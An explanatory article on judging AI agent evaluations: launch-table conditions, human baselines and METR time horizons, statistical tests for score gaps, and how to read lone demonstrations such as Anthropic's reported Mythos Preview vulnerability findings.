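If the rerun still scores below the published result, the tester should report both scores and claim an improvement only if the new agent beats the higher one. The same rule applies when the rerun beats the published score, which can happen if the original team used a poor scaffold.

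Sometimes evaluators can't rerun a model because its developer has withdrawn it. When METR enlarged its set of test tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available (METR, 2026). Evaluators can still run corrected tests on patches saved from a withdrawn model, but those patches can't show how the model would do in a new scaffold.

Testers can roughly estimate how a withdrawn model would score in a new setup by using a model that was tested alongside it and is still available. Suppose the withdrawn model scored 50% and the available one 55% in the old setup, and the available one now scores 61% in the new setup. The withdrawn model might then have scored about 56%. This assumes that the new setup raises both models' scores by the same amount, which is doubtful if one is much weaker. Open-weight models make more durable baselines,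 because testers can keep their own copies.

### How a launch table is made

When a company launches a model, it usually publishes a table of its scores next to its rivals'. The table in Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is better documented than most, and its notes show how many conditions can vary within one table. By default, the Mythos scores are averages over five trials at maximum reasoning effort. The rivals' scores generally come from their developers' own reports or from public leaderboards, although Anthropic ran some tests itself. Several coding benchmarks depart from the default:

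| Benchmark | How the Claude models ran | What they are compared with |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Default settings | Rivals' published scores |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | High effort, in mini-SWE-agent | GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's best leaderboard score, in Google's scaffold |
| FrontierCode | Extra-high effort | Other models at the same effort |
| ProgramBench | 166 of the 200 tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 only, using a near-final version of the model |
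| CursorBench | Maximum effort, in Cursor's product | GPT-5.5 at its highest published effort, also measured by Cursor |

Anthropic dropped 34 ProgramBench tasks because each task's original program failed more than a tenth of its own hidden tests. It also changed its scaffold for Terminal-Bench, because at extra-high effort the old one timed out 2.7 times as often. Both decisions are reasonable, but the new scores aren't directly comparable with scores from the full task set or the old scaffold.

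The advantage of using the score a rival reports for its own model is that the rival had every reason to get the best out of it. For Terminal-Bench, Anthropic put the highest of GPT-5.5's three scores in its table, named the scaffold beside it, and gave the other two scores in the text. The drawback is that the rival chose the settings, and Anthropic's table doesn't list most of them.

Scores lose more detail when others copy them. R&D World merged figures from two Anthropic cards and OpenAI's launch materials into one table. It kept the Codex label but filled some gaps. For example, Anthropic's table has no BrowseComp score for Fable 5, and R&D World put an asterisk there to indicate that Fable effectively matches Mythos. The next person to copy the table could easily replace that asterisk with "88.0%", a score that isn't in Anthropic's card for Fable.

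### Which gaps in the table survive

One test of a lead is whether it holds against every credible score for the rival. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the Claude models' leads over GPT-5.5, in percentage points, are as follows:

| Model | Against 81% (maintainers' run) | Against 83% (Anthropic's run) | Against 83.4% (Codex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | +7.0 | +5.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +3.3 | +1.3 | +0.9 |
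| Claude Opus 4.8 | +1.7 | −0.3 | −0.7 |

Mythos 5 leads in every column, so the scaffold alone doesn't explain its lead. Fable 5's smallest lead is about four of its 445 trials, and Opus 4.8's position depends on the column, so both are best treated as level with GPT-5.5.

On SWE-bench Pro, Mythos 5 leads GPT-5.5 by 21.7 points, far more than the few points by which a strong model's score varies between mature scaffolds. Access to published fixes could explain more of the lead. Opus 4.8's score fell 14 points when Cursor removed that access. Mythos 5 would still lead by about 8 points if its score included a similar benefit and GPT-5.5's included none. So Mythos 5 is probably better at these tasks, but perhaps by much less than 21.7 points.

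Fable 5's lead on FrontierCode is easier to trust. On the 50 hardest tasks, Fable 5 scored 29.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 5.7%, both at extra-high effort. Even at medium effort, Fable 5 beat every other model at any effort, so the effort setting can't explain the lead.

### Evaluators that run every model themselves

Some organisations run many companies' models in their own setup instead of copying scores. They include Epoch AI, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and the academic Holistic Agent Leaderboard. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI gives each model a command line and two file-editing tools, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's. Each run can use 2 million new tokens and reread 20 million stored ones. Models rarely reach these limits unless they get stuck in a loop, so the limits are unlikely to explain a gap between two models' scores.

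Evaluators can also use a shared setup to answer questions they can't answer from launch tables. AISI ran open-weight and closed models on the same cyber tests. The open-weight GLM-5.2 (June 2026) performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on the narrow tasks and about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on the ranges. AISI concluded that the best open-weight model trailed the frontier by four to seven months.

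No single scaffold suits every model. Epoch AI now also publishes results from Claude Code and Codex, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard runs some benchmarks with both a specialised and a general scaffold.

A fault in a shared setup can affect every model tested with it. Of the four leaks that Yang and colleagues confirmed on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, three were in the current software and one was in an older version. If a leak helps all the models equally, their ranking may still be right even though their scores are too high. But an agent that an outside company tests without the leak will look worse than it is when compared with those scores.

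Shared evaluators also publish results later than launch announcements do, and they cover fewer models. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model. The August 2026 copy of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still had no results for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

### What a human baseline measures

The human in "as good as a human" could be a leading expert, a new employee or an unmotivated contractor. Anyone reporting a human baseline should state who took part, what tools they had, what they were paid and whether they were timed.

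METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and security who average about five years of relevant experience. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. In the original study, they earned extra pay for speed or success and had up to eight hours per task.

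METR's contractors are skilled, but they don't know the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who maintains the code every day might need far less time, so an agent that matches the contractors may not match a company's own engineers.

METR usually has about four human attempts per task, and it uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Suppose two engineers finish a task in 2 hours and 4.5 hours, and two others give up after eight. The failed attempts are left out, so the task's length is √(2 × 4.5) = 3 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for failed attempts lengthened the models' measured time horizons by 28–47%.

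Many "human times" are estimates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of METR's 228 tasks had no valid measured time, so METR used an expert's estimate. AISI timed people on just over a third of its narrow cyber tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

A baseline can also be a standard of quality instead of a time. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two models at the top of its capabilities index. This comparison is close to what an employer wants to know, but another employer might set a different standard.

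### From human times to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the subject, turned human times into a scale for AI. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR runs a model about six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

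Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, and α and β are numbers fitted for each model. A larger β means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. Solving for the time at which the chance of success equals *q* gives the horizon:

$$t_q = 2^{\left(\alpha - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right)/\beta}$$

For an invented model with α = 4.9 and β = 0.7, and time in minutes, the 50% horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. For the 80% horizon, ln(0.8/0.2) is about 1.39, which gives about 32 minutes. The same model could therefore be reported as a "two-hour" or a "half-hour" model, depending on the success rate chosen.

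A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

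### How fast the horizons have grown

AISI applies the method to its narrow cyber suite, using 80% reliability and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised this estimate, saying the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The first rate multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 in a year and the second by about 5.9.

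Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came in well above both trends. AISI couldn't say by how much, because both models succeeded almost every time on the suite's longest tasks. The longest takes a person about 12 hours, so AISI had no tasks hard enough to show where the models' success rate would drop. Without the token limit, AISI couldn't calculate a horizon for either model. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but newer models gain more from extra tokens, so it may also understate the rate of progress.

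Leaving out any one model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it doesn't depend on a single model. Other groups have found similar rates. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results, also at 80% reliability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study with ten security professionals that found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The agreement suggests that the result doesn't depend heavily on the choice of tasks, but it is weaker evidence for the method, which all three share.

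METR ran into the same ceiling as AISI. In January 2026, it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 soon reached a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

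Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further set of longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and METR's newest figures come from these tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, so "a working week" is less certain than METR's earlier figures for shorter tasks.

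The new suite also includes work that software can't grade. METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Even so, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, whereas a year earlier it had rated every model clearly below it.

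### Objections to time horizons

The shape of the fitted curve affects the estimated time horizon. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, because it failed every task lasting two to four hours and those failures lowered the whole curve. METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves would shorten recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and lengthen their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

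Equal steps on the scale also don't mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI systems than 2-minute tasks. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The growth rate is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons are. ErnestScribbler found that if the measured human times were all too long or too short by the typical difference between people, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all tasks equally shifts every model's horizon by the same factor, so it doesn't change the growth rate. But if METR's stronger engineers tended to get the harder tasks, the growth rate could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler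 had no data to test this.

Studies have found that an agent's risk of going wrong seems to fall as a task goes on. If the risk were the same in every minute, a horizon would work like a half-life, and a two-hour 50% horizon would imply an 80% horizon of about 39 minutes. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce this apparent fall even if the risk within each task never changed. A user therefore can't infer from a horizon whether an agent that has worked well for an hour is now safer to leave alone.

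The most practical objection is that time horizons measured on one kind of work may not apply to another. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on everyday computer tasks, 76.3% of the tasks that were hard for people were also hard for agents, but so were 44.4% of the tasks that were easy for people. Agents had trouble seeing and handling what was on the screen, which has little to do with how long a task takes a person.

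The gap may be just as large for work inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate horizons on tasks from their own work. At 80% success, the horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's trend were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam inferred the longer horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's in more than length. But OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on work its employees assign than on METR's original tasks, so a buyer shouldn't expect an agent with a estimated nine-hour horizon to do a day of an engineer's work.

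## Deciding whether a difference is real

Even in a fair comparison, one agent can score a few points higher by luck. A tester can use statistics to estimate how large a gap luck alone would often produce. Statistics can't correct a faulty benchmark, because a verifier that rejects correct patches will keep rejecting them no matter how many tasks the benchmark has.

### Two sources of chance

The first source of variation in scores is the choice of tasks. A benchmark's 500 bugs are a sample of the bugs it could have contained, and another 500 of the same kind would give a somewhat different score.

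The second is the agent itself, which may pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. *WatchPoint* (2026), which tests agents on web development, compared the first attempts from two runs of the same model in the same setup. The pass/fail result differed on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%), and on one project the pass rate fell from 30% to zero. Both runs used temperature 0, a setting that is supposed to make a model always choose the most likely next token. Bjarnason and colleagues traced one such case on a Django task. The model wrote the same 93 tokens in both runs, then continued with "Let me search" in the run that failed and "Let me check" in the run that succeeded.

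### The margin of error on one score

If an agent has one run at each of *n* tasks and passes a share *p* of them, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the agent would get on an endless supply of similar tasks. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points and the margin is 3.5 points, so the true score could plausibly be anywhere from 76.5% to 83.5%. For the same score on 50 tasks, the margin would be 11 points.

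That formula covers both sources of chance together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates them:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{V_{\text{tasks}} + V_{\text{runs}}/K}{n}$$

Here *K* is the number of runs per task. V<sub>tasks</sub> measures how much the agent's chance of success differs between tasks, and V<sub>runs</sub> measures how much its results differ between runs of the same task. Extra runs shrink only the second term, because repeating a task shows how hard that task is but not how hard the tasks outside the benchmark are.

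In Miller's example, the agent's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the tasks. Running each task four times instead of once halves the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of runs can remove more than two-thirds of it. With 500 tasks, the margin of error would be 4.4 points with one run per task and would never fall below 2.5 points with more runs.

A common mistake is to count every run as a separate task. Claude Mythos 5's score of 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 comes from five attempts at each of 89 tasks. Treating these as 445 independent results gives a margin of error of 3.0 points. If all five attempts at each task had given the same result, the repeats would have added no information and the margin would be 6.8 points. The right figure is somewhere between the two, and a tester can find it by averaging the five attempts at each task and calculating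 the margin from the 89 averages.

Not every claim has to account for both run-to-run variation and the choice of tasks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of questions like them. If the claim is only that one agent solves more of these 500 tasks than another, enough repeated runs can establish it. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical variation they measured, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs per agent and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. A buyer who wants to know which agent will fix more of their own bugs must also allow for the choice of tasks, because those bugs aren't in the benchmark.

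Those run counts come from open-weight models, and other models may vary more or less. *EvoWeb* (2026), another web development benchmark, ran several closed models three times each. The standard deviation of the grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but the difference suggests that testers should measure the variation for each model instead of using a figure from another.

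### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Suppose agent A solves 396 of 500 tasks and agent B solves 385 of the same 500, a gap of 2.2 points.

| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A solves** | 360 | 36 |
| **A fails** | 25 | 79 |

Both agents attempted the same tasks, so much of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out in the gap between their scores. A paired comparison accounts for this by using the difference between the agents on each task. Treating the scores as if they came from different tasks gives a margin of 5.1 points on the gap, which is too wide.

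McNemar's test is the standard paired test for pass-or-fail results. It uses only the 61 tasks on which the agents disagree, not the 439 on which they agree. If neither agent is better, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the chance that 61 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 36 to 25, in either direction. Here it is about 0.20, or one in five.

By convention, researchers call a difference significant if p is below 0.05. With 61 disagreements, the split must be at least 39 to 22, a gap of 17 tasks or 3.4 points. A gap of 15 tasks gives a p-value of about 0.07.

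Calculating p requires the number of tasks that each model solved and the other didn't, as well as the size of the gap. If A had solved every task that B solved and 11 more, the gap would still be 11 tasks, but the split would be 11 to 0 and p would be about 0.001. This is another reason to publish a verdict for every instance. When a developer publishes only totals, readers can use the rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) that the standard error of the gap on shared tasks is usually about the same as that of a single score, a pattern found across many benchmarks and pairs of models. At 80% on 500 tasks, a gap of less than about 3.5 points could therefore easily be luck.

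McNemar's test uses one pass-or-fail result per agent per task. With several runs, the tester can average each agent's results on each task, take the difference between the agents, and divide the standard deviation of those differences by the square root of the number of tasks to get the standard error. Repeated runs often help more when comparing two agents than when estimating one agent's score. On SWE-bench Verified, Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model. After pairing, the choice of tasks contributed about a sixth as much to the standard error as the variation between answers to the same task, which averaging reduces. Repeated runs would probably help less when the models are less similar.

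A p-value of 0.20 doesn't show that A and B are equally good. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from −0.9 to +5.3 points, so A could be slightly worse or clearly better. To show that two agents are practically equal, a tester has to set in advance the largest difference that would not matter, and then show that the whole interval is within that limit. If that limit were 2 points, this result would not show that A and B are practically equal, because the interval extends to +5.3.

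### The top of the SWE-bench leaderboard

In their September 2026 analysis of 254 SWE-bench submissions, Liu and colleagues applied McNemar's test to neighbours on the leaderboards. They found no statistically significant difference between any of the 29 adjacent pairs in the top thirty on SWE-bench Verified, where the lowest p-value was 0.545. The median gap in these pairs was one task, but the median number of tasks that only one of the two submissions solved was 61, as in the example above.

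The top ten submissions all solved 285 of the 500 tasks and all failed another 51, so only the remaining 164 distinguish any of them. Dropping tasks on which the leaders agree makes the scores look further apart. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty on the 209 tasks that distinguished the top twenty, the spread grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points. They still couldn't separate any adjacent pair, because McNemar's test already used only the tasks on which the two submissions differed.

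The test detects differences when they are large enough. On the full SWE-bench test set of 2,294 tasks, it separated 14 of 23 adjacent pairs of submissions. Scores there ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, and the median gap between neighbours was 42 tasks. Even on Verified, submissions further apart in the ranking often differ significantly, and Liu and colleagues sort the top thirty into three rough tiers.

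The submissions date from 2023–2025 and the best of them scored 79.2%, so the analysis doesn't directly cover the models of 2026. Each submission was also a single run, and the tests treat that run's verdicts as given, so they don't fully account for how much another run might have differed. As with agents A and B, failing to separate two neighbours doesn't show that they are equal. The analysis does show that the difference between first and fifth place on that leaderboard is a poor reason to choose one product over another.

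### What ten runs on a cyber range can settle

The usual margin of error breaks down with very few runs. If every run succeeds, *p* is 1, the standard error is zero and the formula implies complete certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated data and found them too narrow even with 100 results. One of the replacements they recommend is the Wilson interval:

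$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. These are the intervals for some of the published range results:

| Result | Success rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| First version of Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
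| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

A tester can compare AISI's two Mythos Preview results with Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts from separate runs. If both versions had the same chance of success, nine successes in 20 runs would split at least as unevenly as 6 to 3 about 37% of the time. The later checkpoint may well be better, but these counts provide hardly any evidence of it.

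With ten runs each, two models generally have to differ by six successes for p to fall below 0.05, or by five if one of them succeeded every time or never. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by UK AISI and the US government's AI testing centre, has results close to that threshold. The Chinese model Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 runs, while the two best models completed it in 6 and 7. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.06 for 1 against 6 and 0.02 for 1 against 7. The report has stronger evidence from ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 reached the most serious kind of exploit on none of the 41 tasks and the leading models reached it on an average of 20. If a rival reached it on exactly 20, the two models would disagree on 20 tasks, all in the rival's favour. By McNemar's test, luck would produce a split that one-sided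 about twice in a million comparisons.

Kimi K3's one completion shows that it can carry out the whole attack, although its success rate could be anywhere from 2% to 40%. But failing all ten runs is weak evidence that a model can't carry out the attack, because its success rate could still be as high as 28%.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts but may still fail occasionally, since a model that succeeds 80% of the time has about a 7% chance of 12 successes in a row. With so few runs, excluding even one can also change the estimate. The interval for GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes in 11 runs starts at 74%, but it would start at 65% if the interrupted twelfth run counted as a failure. GPT-6.2 Astra clearly outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, the control model. Even if Sol had made only three attempts and failed them all, comparing those failures with GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes would give a p-value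 of about 0.002.

All of these intervals come from repeated attempts at one network, so they don't cover how the model would do on another. Adding more runs doesn't change this, because the testers would still have a sample of one network.

### Choosing the best of many tries

The standard tests are valid only if the tester didn't choose the result because it was high. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the small model Qwen3-32B ten times in the same configuration. It averaged 23.9%, and its best run scored 26.4%, so publishing only the best run would have overstated the model's average by 2.5 points.

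Trying many configurations has the same effect. Suppose a team tests ten equally good prompts, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest-scoring prompt will on average score 2.3 points above its true level, so the team may honestly believe it has found a better prompt. With 20 prompts, the average overestimate is 2.8 points.

Testing many differences also produces false alarms. If 20 new versions are no better than the old one, and the team tests each independently at the 0.05 level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significantly different. The simplest correction is to divide 0.05 by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 would need a p-value below 0.0025. Among the 435 possible pairs in the top thirty on SWE-bench Verified, a slightly less strict correction reduces the number of significant differences from 194 to 41.

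As with scaffolds, it is better to test the winning configuration once on fresh tasks than to rerun it on the same ones. A rerun removes the advantage of a lucky run, but the configuration may still suit those particular tasks unusually well. The report should also state how many configurations the team tried.

Reporting pass@k for one agent beside pass@1 for another is a more obvious form of selection. In one scaffold, the open-weight model Devstral-2 scored 63.5% on SWE-bench Verified with pass@1 and 76.2% with pass@5, a difference of 12.7 points for the same model. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) found that allowing four attempts raised scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points on tau2-bench, a successor to τ-bench. A significance test doesn't guard against this, because the gap is real even though it doesn't measure which agent is better.

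### Tasks from the same project

The formulas so far also assume that tasks are independent, but SWE-bench's tasks come from only 12 projects. An agent that handles Django's code well will tend to do well on many Django tasks, so each additional Django task provides less information than a task from a new project would.

If *n* tasks come in equal groups of *m*, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about as much as this many independent tasks:

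$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If 500 tasks are split equally among 12 projects, and results within a project have an assumed correlation of only 0.05, the effective number of independent tasks is about 165. The margin of error on a score of 80% grows from 3.5 percentage points to about 6. The real correlation could be higher or lower, and 12 projects are too few to estimate it well. Miller measured the effect on a reading test with many questions about each passage and found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

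Pairing also helps here, since a project that is easy for both agents doesn't affect the gap between them. But one agent may be better at particular projects, so the mix of projects can affect which agent wins. Huang compared all 45 pairs in the SWE-bench Verified top ten, counting each project equally instead of each task, and treated any gap below 2 points as too small to matter. Only five pairs had a clear winner that didn't depend on the weighting, and none did under a stricter interval that accounts for the 45 comparisons.

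### How many tasks a comparison needs

A tester should work out the required number of tasks before running anything. For a paired comparison with one run per task, Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula that amounts to

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is the true gap and *d* is the share of tasks on which the agents disagree. The 7.85 corresponds to a significance level of 0.05 and an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. The table assumes independent tasks. Its first column uses the disagreement rate from the example of agents A and B. The last column is for agents tested on different tasks, with the better one scoring 80%.

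| True gap | Same tasks, 12.2% disagreement | Same tasks, 20% disagreement | Different tasks (per agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,400 | 3,900 | 6,500 |
| 5 points | 380 | 620 | 1,100 |
| 10 points | 90 | 150 | 290 |

SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks are therefore enough to detect a 5-point gap between two similar agents, but far too few to detect a 2-point gap. The numbers in the bottom row are slightly too low, because the formula is less accurate for small samples. Kotawala also warns that several common calculators are designed for unpaired tests. Users who adjust the output for pairing in the obvious way can end up with half the tasks they need.

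Very small benchmarks can detect only very large gaps between agents. If two agents get different results on five tasks or fewer, McNemar's test can't give a p-value below 0.05, even if the same agent does better on all of them. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) point out in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* that on 48 SWE-bench tasks, the smallest gap that could be significant is therefore six tasks, or 12.5 points. In their data, the highest-scoring agent's run cost $170.78, and an agent whose run cost $34.16 scored 14.6 points lower. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they could not tell whether the more expensive agent was really better.

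Running only part of a benchmark saves money but can leave a comparison undecided. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed completed evaluations to see how soon partial results supported the same conclusions as the full ones. On τ-bench a small share of the tasks was enough, but on SWE-bench Verified it took nearly all of them.

When a tester has no more tasks to add, running each task more times can partly make up for the shortage. In one of Miller's examples, two agents attempt 198 tasks, and going from one run per task to ten reduces the smallest gap the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Getting the same precision from single runs would take about 610 tasks. Repeating the original tasks takes more than three times as many runs in total, but the tester can start immediately instead of waiting for someone to write and check another 412 tasks.

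## What a claim without a benchmark or baseline can show

Every method in the last section needs a count of attempts and successes, but some of the best-known claims about AI agents come without one. For example, a company announces that its agent found a decades-old security flaw or rewrote a large program, and offers the result as evidence. The task isn't in any benchmark, and often no other system has tried it.

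### Why a lone success is hard to interpret

A sceptic can argue that nobody can interpret a claim made without a benchmark or baseline. A bare report of success does not show how many attempts it took, how much people helped, what it cost, or whether an older or cheaper system would have done the same.

The number of attempts alone can change the conclusion. Suppose each attempt costs $50 and a company reports one success.

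| What happened | Success rate | 95% Wilson interval | Cost of the success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 attempt | 100% | 21–100% | $50 |
| 1 success in 200 attempts | 0.5% | 0.1–2.8% | $10,000 |

The two announcements could be identical even though the intervals don't overlap. An agent with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰), so a company that makes that many attempts will probably have a success to announce.

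An honest report that an agent "worked first time" can still mislead. If 200 teams each try an agent once and only the one team that succeeds writes about it, readers see one success in one attempt instead of one success in 200.

### What a verified result still proves

Even without a benchmark or baseline, outsiders can check a working program or a vulnerability. If it holds up, it shows that the result was possible with the model, scaffold, budget and human help used, however many attempts failed. Sometimes that is enough to make a decision. For example, a software maker has to fix a real flaw whether the agent found it on the first attempt or the thousandth.

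Demonstrations can also cover work that benchmarks miss. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical account of the model, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain that Mythos Preview had mostly saturated their cyber benchmarks. When they asked the model to exploit known flaws in the Linux operating system, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs, so its results could partly reflect memory. They therefore turned to zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that even the software's makers don't yet know about.

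A demonstration sets a lower bound on what a system can do under the conditions used. It doesn't give a success rate, rank the system against others, or show whether the result came from the model, the scaffold, the money spent or the people involved.

### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also claimed a large improvement in exploiting vulnerabilities (turning them into working attacks).

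The best-known find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines over the network. Carlini and colleagues made about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD for under $20,000 in total. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but they point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The $50 figure therefore greatly understates the cost of finding the flaw. The $20,000 also paid for several dozen other findings, so it overstates the cost of a typical one.

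The amount of human help varied. In FreeBSD, a related operating system, the model found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that takes full control of a server, with no human help after the initial request. For some of the browser exploits, researchers worked with the model to make the attack more severe. The model failed to produce a working remote attack from several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of that system, but it did write exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

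Some of Anthropic's evidence did include a baseline. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment, though the test left out the browser's outer layers of protection. Anthropic also ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. Mythos Preview took full control of ten targets, while two older models took control of none. These comparisons are better evidence of progress than the old bugs, because the older models faced the same tasks. The second also gives a rate for Mythos Preview of about one full takeover per 700 runs.

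### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could examine the few flaws that already had fixes, including those in OpenBSD and FreeBSD. More than 99% of the flaws had no fix, so Anthropic withheld their details. For some of the unfixed flaws it published a hash, a short code computed from a file. Nobody can work out the file from the hash or produce a different file that matches it. When Anthropic releases a report, readers will be able to check it against the hash and confirm that Anthropic had the same file in April. Until then, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, the file could be empty.

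The claim about thousands of serious flaws also relies on extrapolation from 198 reports that security contractors reviewed. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. But Anthropic sends the most severe findings to human reviewers, so those 198 may not be typical. The 89% figure also doesn't measure how often the model raises false alarms. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that readers can't tell whether the showcased examples are representative without knowing how many false alarms the model's unfiltered output contains.

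That objection is weaker for memory errors, which Anthropic mainly looked for, because a standard tool detects the illegal memory access when the program runs. It is stronger for logic errors, such as a login check that a user can bypass, because no tool can confirm them as clearly.

### Epoch AI's review

Independent tests soon supported part of the claim, and AISI found the clearest improvement on its cyber ranges. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models, partly because several tests had used an earlier, weaker checkpoint of Mythos Preview.

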